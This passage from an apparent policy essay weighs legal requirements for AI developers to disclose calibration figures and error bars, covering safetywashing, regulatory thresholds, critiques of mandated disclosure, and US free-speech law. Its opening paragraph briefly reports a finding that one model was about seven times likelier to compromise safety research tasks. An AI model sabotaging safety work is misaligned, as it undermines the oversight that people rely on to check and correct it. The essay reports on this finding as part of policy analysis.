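Simula's other main criticism is that the card put a reassuring headline over a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and judged Anthropic better than its competitors at comparing its models with theirs and at disclosing when test questions had leaked into training data. Error bars would not correct a misleading headline. A rule requiring counts of failures and tasks would help more, because a sevenfold rise could be from 1 failure in 10,000 tasks to 7 in 10,000,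 or from 1 in 10 to 7 in 10.

A developer can also make a model look good by choosing a favorable test. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, had a small open model write 3,200 texts about men and women of two religions in four occupations. They used four kinds of prompt and took 5% as the rate of stereotyped wording that an audit might flag. The model's rate was above 5% for all four groups when it continued a story, and below 5% for all four when it wrote a personnel memo. An auditor could have passed or failed the model by choosing one kind of prompt, without misreporting anything. This study was about fairness, but developers can choose among calibration tests in the same way, as Meyer and colleagues' trivia test showed.

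Chae and colleagues discuss the same incentive in model cards generally and connect it with "safetywashing", in which a company creates an appearance of safety by disclosing information or satisfying formal metrics that do little to make its product safer. Of the 500 models they examined, 498 had a card and 376 had fields for safety information. But the safety sections often gave only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and did not describe any test or the conditions under which the safeguards fail.

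Developers could also use a required calibration figure for safetywashing, for example by presenting a low ECE on trivia questions as though it showed that their model was safe to use in a hospital. Chae and colleagues concede that self-reporting bias affects any system of this kind, including the safety card they propose. They suggest supplementing the card with outside audits, checks by the platforms that host models, and independent tests.

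### What users and regulators would gain

Suppose a clinic's software passes on a model's answers about drug doses when the model gives them 95% confidence, and sends the rest to a pharmacist. If the model is calibrated, about 50 of every 1,000 answers that skip the pharmacist will be wrong. If only 80% of those answers are right, 200 will be wrong. Patients can't check the doses, but the software's maker could raise the cut-off or recalibrate the model if it knew the model was overconfident.

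Federal judge Jesus Bernal accepted a similar argument in March 2026, in a case about California's law on disclosing training data. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he wrote that a consumer might want to know whether a developer had used certain medical data, to judge the model's reliability. A calibration figure for medical questions would be more direct evidence of reliability than a list of datasets.

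The best reply is that most people who use a chatbot never see a confidence figure and couldn't use a published average to work out which answer to doubt. This weakens the case for a consumer label, but it doesn't apply to the clinic's supplier, which sees the confidence figures. The supplier can also measure the gap itself if it has enough medical questions with known answers, though a small supplier may not.

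Regulators also have reason to want error bars because chance can put a model's score on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored 80% or more on a test of dangerous knowledge, and a model would score 82% over an unlimited supply of such questions. On a 100-question test, it would score below 80% about a quarter of the time. A developer that ran three such tests and submitted the lowest score would avoid the safeguards nearly 60% of the time. On a single 1,000-question test, the chance of avoiding them would be about 5%.

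The regulator could instead exempt a model only if the upper end of its 95% interval was below 80%. On a 100-question test, the model would need to score 71 or less, which a model with a true rate of 82% would do less than 1% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 75%, which belongs below the threshold, would also fail to qualify about four times in five unless its developer ran a longer test. A regulator might welcome that, because the developer would have to pay for the testing needed to reduce the uncertainty.

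However, the regulator could receive the intervals in confidence, as the EU's AI Office can. The need to apply thresholds therefore supports a duty to report the intervals to the regulator, but not necessarily to publish them.

### Whether anyone would read the figures

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) makes the best-known case against legal disclosure requirements. Ben-Shahar and Schneider found several hundred disclosure laws in three American states, on subjects from payday loans to dog breeding, and reviewed research on how well such laws work. They concluded that mandated disclosure regularly fails. For it to succeed, lawmakers have to identify the right information, companies have to supply it properly, and people have to read, understand and use it. If any of these steps fails, the others are wasted. They also argue that the costs generally exceed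 the benefits and that disclosure laws can take the place of better regulation.

Their later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), extends the argument. Schneider rejects the common reply that simpler documents would solve the problem. In Legal News' *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*, he says that decades of attempts to simplify mortgage disclosures have failed, and that neither he nor Ben-Shahar reads all of his own.

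System cards are open to the same criticism. The cards Campsie and colleagues collected averaged about 30,700 words, which takes about two hours to read at 250 words a minute. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), part of a series of very long reviews of such cards, Mowshowitz admits to skipping parts of Anthropic's 319 pages. Every required item also draws attention away from the others, so a page of calibration diagrams could make a worrying safety result easier to miss.

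Eric Orts of the Wharton School answers Ben-Shahar and Schneider in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*. He accepts much of their evidence about consumer loans and medical consent, but thinks they overlook disclosures that seem to work, such as fuel-economy figures for cars and audited company accounts. Collecting the information may also lead a company to examine itself, whether or not customers read it. Orts offers examples rather than measurements, and concedes that disclosure doesn't always change a market.

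Some evidence suggests that mandatory disclosure changes how companies behave. In November 2026 a federal appeals court credited studies in which mandatory reporting reduced companies' greenhouse gas emissions by about 7% to 8%, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The effect on calibration might be even larger, because developers can sometimes correct it with little effort, as Kadavath and colleagues did with their temperature adjustment. A developer that was required to measure calibration and found a large gap would have a strong reason to correct it, even if no customer read the disclosure.

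Chae and colleagues' second reply is that Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism concerns ordinary consumers, while model cards are for technically capable people who build on a model. The reply is persuasive for a reliability diagram in a technical appendix, but much less so for a warning in a chatbot window. Chae and colleagues still conclude that a card should contain few required items.

### Fixing the wrong measure

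A law that names a specific measurement can easily remain in force after that measurement stops being useful. If a 2023 statute had required the kind of calibration diagrams OpenAI published for GPT-4, developers would now have to report token probabilities on MMLU, even though these have become a poor guide to accuracy now that models write out their reasoning. Newer tests also become outdated. Campsie and colleagues point out that scores on several familiar tests have bunched near the top, and that replacing a test interrupts comparisons with older models.

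Developers could also game the requirement, since attaching the same confidence to every answer can produce a perfect ECE. Legislators could guard against both problems by leaving the details to an agency that can revise them. They could also require developers to release the confidence and the mark for each answer rather than a summary, so that anyone could calculate the ECE, the Brier score or a measure invented later. Developers could do this even for private tests by withholding the questions, though outsiders could not then check the marks.

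An average can hide overconfidence in one subject, and this is harder to fix by rule. Reporting every subject separately would leave few questions for each. If a 1,000-question test covered 42 topics, the number in AA-Omniscience, each topic would have about 24 questions and a margin of error of about 19 points. Some topics would look alarming by chance. A required breakdown would therefore need either a much longer test or fewer, broader groups.

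### Small and open-weight developers

The computation needed to measure calibration depends mostly on how evaluators obtain the model's confidence. Asking the model to state a percentage adds a few words to each answer. Sampling, which means asking the same question many times and checking how often the answers agree, takes far more computation. OpenAI's researchers needed 432,600 answers from each model to measure calibration this way on SimpleQA. A law that required repeated sampling would be easy for OpenAI to meet but might be a burden for a university group.

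The American state laws place most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which largely answers this objection. The EU's AI Act also generally exempts developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence from preparing documentation for companies that build on it, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Open-weight models raise a different difficulty because anyone can train them further. This can change their calibration, so the original developer's figure may be wrong for the version a hospital installs. Chae and colleagues note that documentation often becomes detached from a model as people modify and re-release it. A duty on the original developer couldn't solve this, and a duty on everyone who modifies a model would apply to hobbyists too. But outsiders can read an open-weight model's token probabilities and run it as often as they like,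 so exempting open-weight models would lose less information than exempting closed ones.

### Details that could help attackers

Developers have good reason to withhold some parts of a dangerous-capability test. A sample question about a pathogen, or an explanation of how testers got a model to answer it, could help someone with bad intentions.

Error bars reveal almost nothing that would help an attacker. In its September card, Anthropic already named hacking tests on which Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Adding the number of attempts and an error bar to each score would not give an attacker a new method.

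Publishing calibration figures can help attackers. Someone using a model to plan a weapon needs to know which answers to trust, as an honest user does. A breakdown showing that the model was reliable on one step of the work and overconfident on another would help them judge. Developers could give such figures to a regulator and publish calibration only for harmless subjects.

### Free speech in the United States

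American courts treat a law that makes a company publish information as a regulation of the company's speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that a court may apply.

| Standard | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
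| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that credited the emissions studies, made a distinction that could matter for AI. It was ruling on two California climate laws that business groups had challenged, partly because of what they called massive costs (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). The right-hand column below shows the parallel with AI, which the court did not consider.

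| What the company must disclose | Ninth Circuit, November 2026 | Closest parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys | Probably constitutional | Calibration and error bars from the developer's own tests |
| Emissions of its suppliers and customers | Probably unconstitutional | Error rates in products that others build on the model |
| Its assessment of climate-related financial risks | Probably unconstitutional | The probability that the model will cause a catastrophe |

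According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court distinguished facts about past emissions from predictions about uncertain future conditions and from value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject. By this reasoning, a law could probably require a developer to publish that its model failed in 3 of 1,000 trials, but a law requiring the developer to publish its own estimate of the risk to humanity would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments that California and other states already require fall between these two cases.

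The climate ruling is not an exact parallel because the court tied emissions figures to investors' decisions. A state would have to show that calibration figures similarly help people choose between models. Judge Bernal accepted that reasoning for training data when he refused to block California's law, but he applied intermediate scrutiny and saw a "distinct possibility" that the developer, xAI, would eventually win. xAI has appealed, and the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The climate ruling is also preliminary and came from a divided panel, and WilmerHale expects further review.

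A developer could also challenge a requirement in court by arguing that scientists dispute the best measure of calibration. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe cases in which courts struck down cancer warnings because scientists disputed the risk. They advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, which could reduce the risk of such a challenge. For example, a law could require a developer to report that 400 of 500 answers given at 90% confidence were right, without requiring it to publish the conclusion that its model is overconfident, to which it might object.

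### Four designs

Legislators could rely on a voluntary standard, or they could require developers to comply or explain, which means publishing the figures or a reason for leaving them out. They could also write a metric into law, or have an outside body test every model on questions that developers haven't seen. The table compares how each design would handle five problems. It assumes that the statutory metric is ECE alone, measured by the developer using a prescribed test and method.

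| Problem | Voluntary standard | Comply or explain | Statutory metric | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer never measured calibration | Missed | Exposed | Prevented | Solved by the body's own test |
| It chose the most flattering method | Missed | Exposed if it must justify its method | Prevented | Prevented |
| The model gives every answer the same confidence | Missed | Exposed if the standard includes resolution | Missed | Exposed if the body reports resolution |
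| A safety score rests on too few trials | Missed | Exposed | Missed | Exposed only for tests the body runs |
| The risk verdict is too optimistic | Missed | Sometimes exposed | Missed | Mostly missed |

A voluntary standard would cost the least, since only willing developers would bear any expense, and it would help them report consistently. But it would miss the developers that matter most, because those with bad results could ignore it.

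A comply-or-explain rule would add little to that cost, and it would restore one of the conditions for unravelling because buyers could no longer overlook a developer's silence. HTI-1 contained a small version of this rule, which required software to indicate when no outside test results were available. The main weakness is that every developer could give the same boilerplate explanation, such as that calibration "does not apply to open-ended answers". A regulator would need the power to reject that explanation for a test of short factual questions. Requiring developers to explain themselves might also face a stronger free-speech challenge than requiring them to report a number.

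A metric set by law would make developers' figures comparable at a modest cost to each developer, but legislators would have to keep revising it. It would also create the strongest incentive to game the measure, because developers run the test themselves and know exactly what is scored.

Having an outside body run the tests would cost the public the most. The body would need roughly 680 answers to measure accuracy to within three percentage points in a confidence group where about 80% of answers are right. Five such groups would take about 3,400 questions if the answers were spread evenly, slightly more than AA-Omniscience now contains. The body would also have to keep writing new questions, because each test of a closed model sends them through the developer's computers. It would need access to the version that customers use, with the same safeguards, or its results would describe a different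 product. The advantage is that developers could not choose the questions or train on them in advance.

This design would also raise fewer free-speech problems, since the body would publish its own findings. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit named state-generated estimates as a less burdensome alternative to making companies report their suppliers' emissions. But it rejected the argument that California should have developed its own estimates of companies' own emissions. A state could therefore probably either produce calibration figures itself or require companies to report them.

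Hidden questions would do little to test a developer's claim that catastrophe is unlikely. A comply-or-explain rule could do slightly more, by requiring the developer to name the findings that would change its conclusion or admit that it has not identified any.
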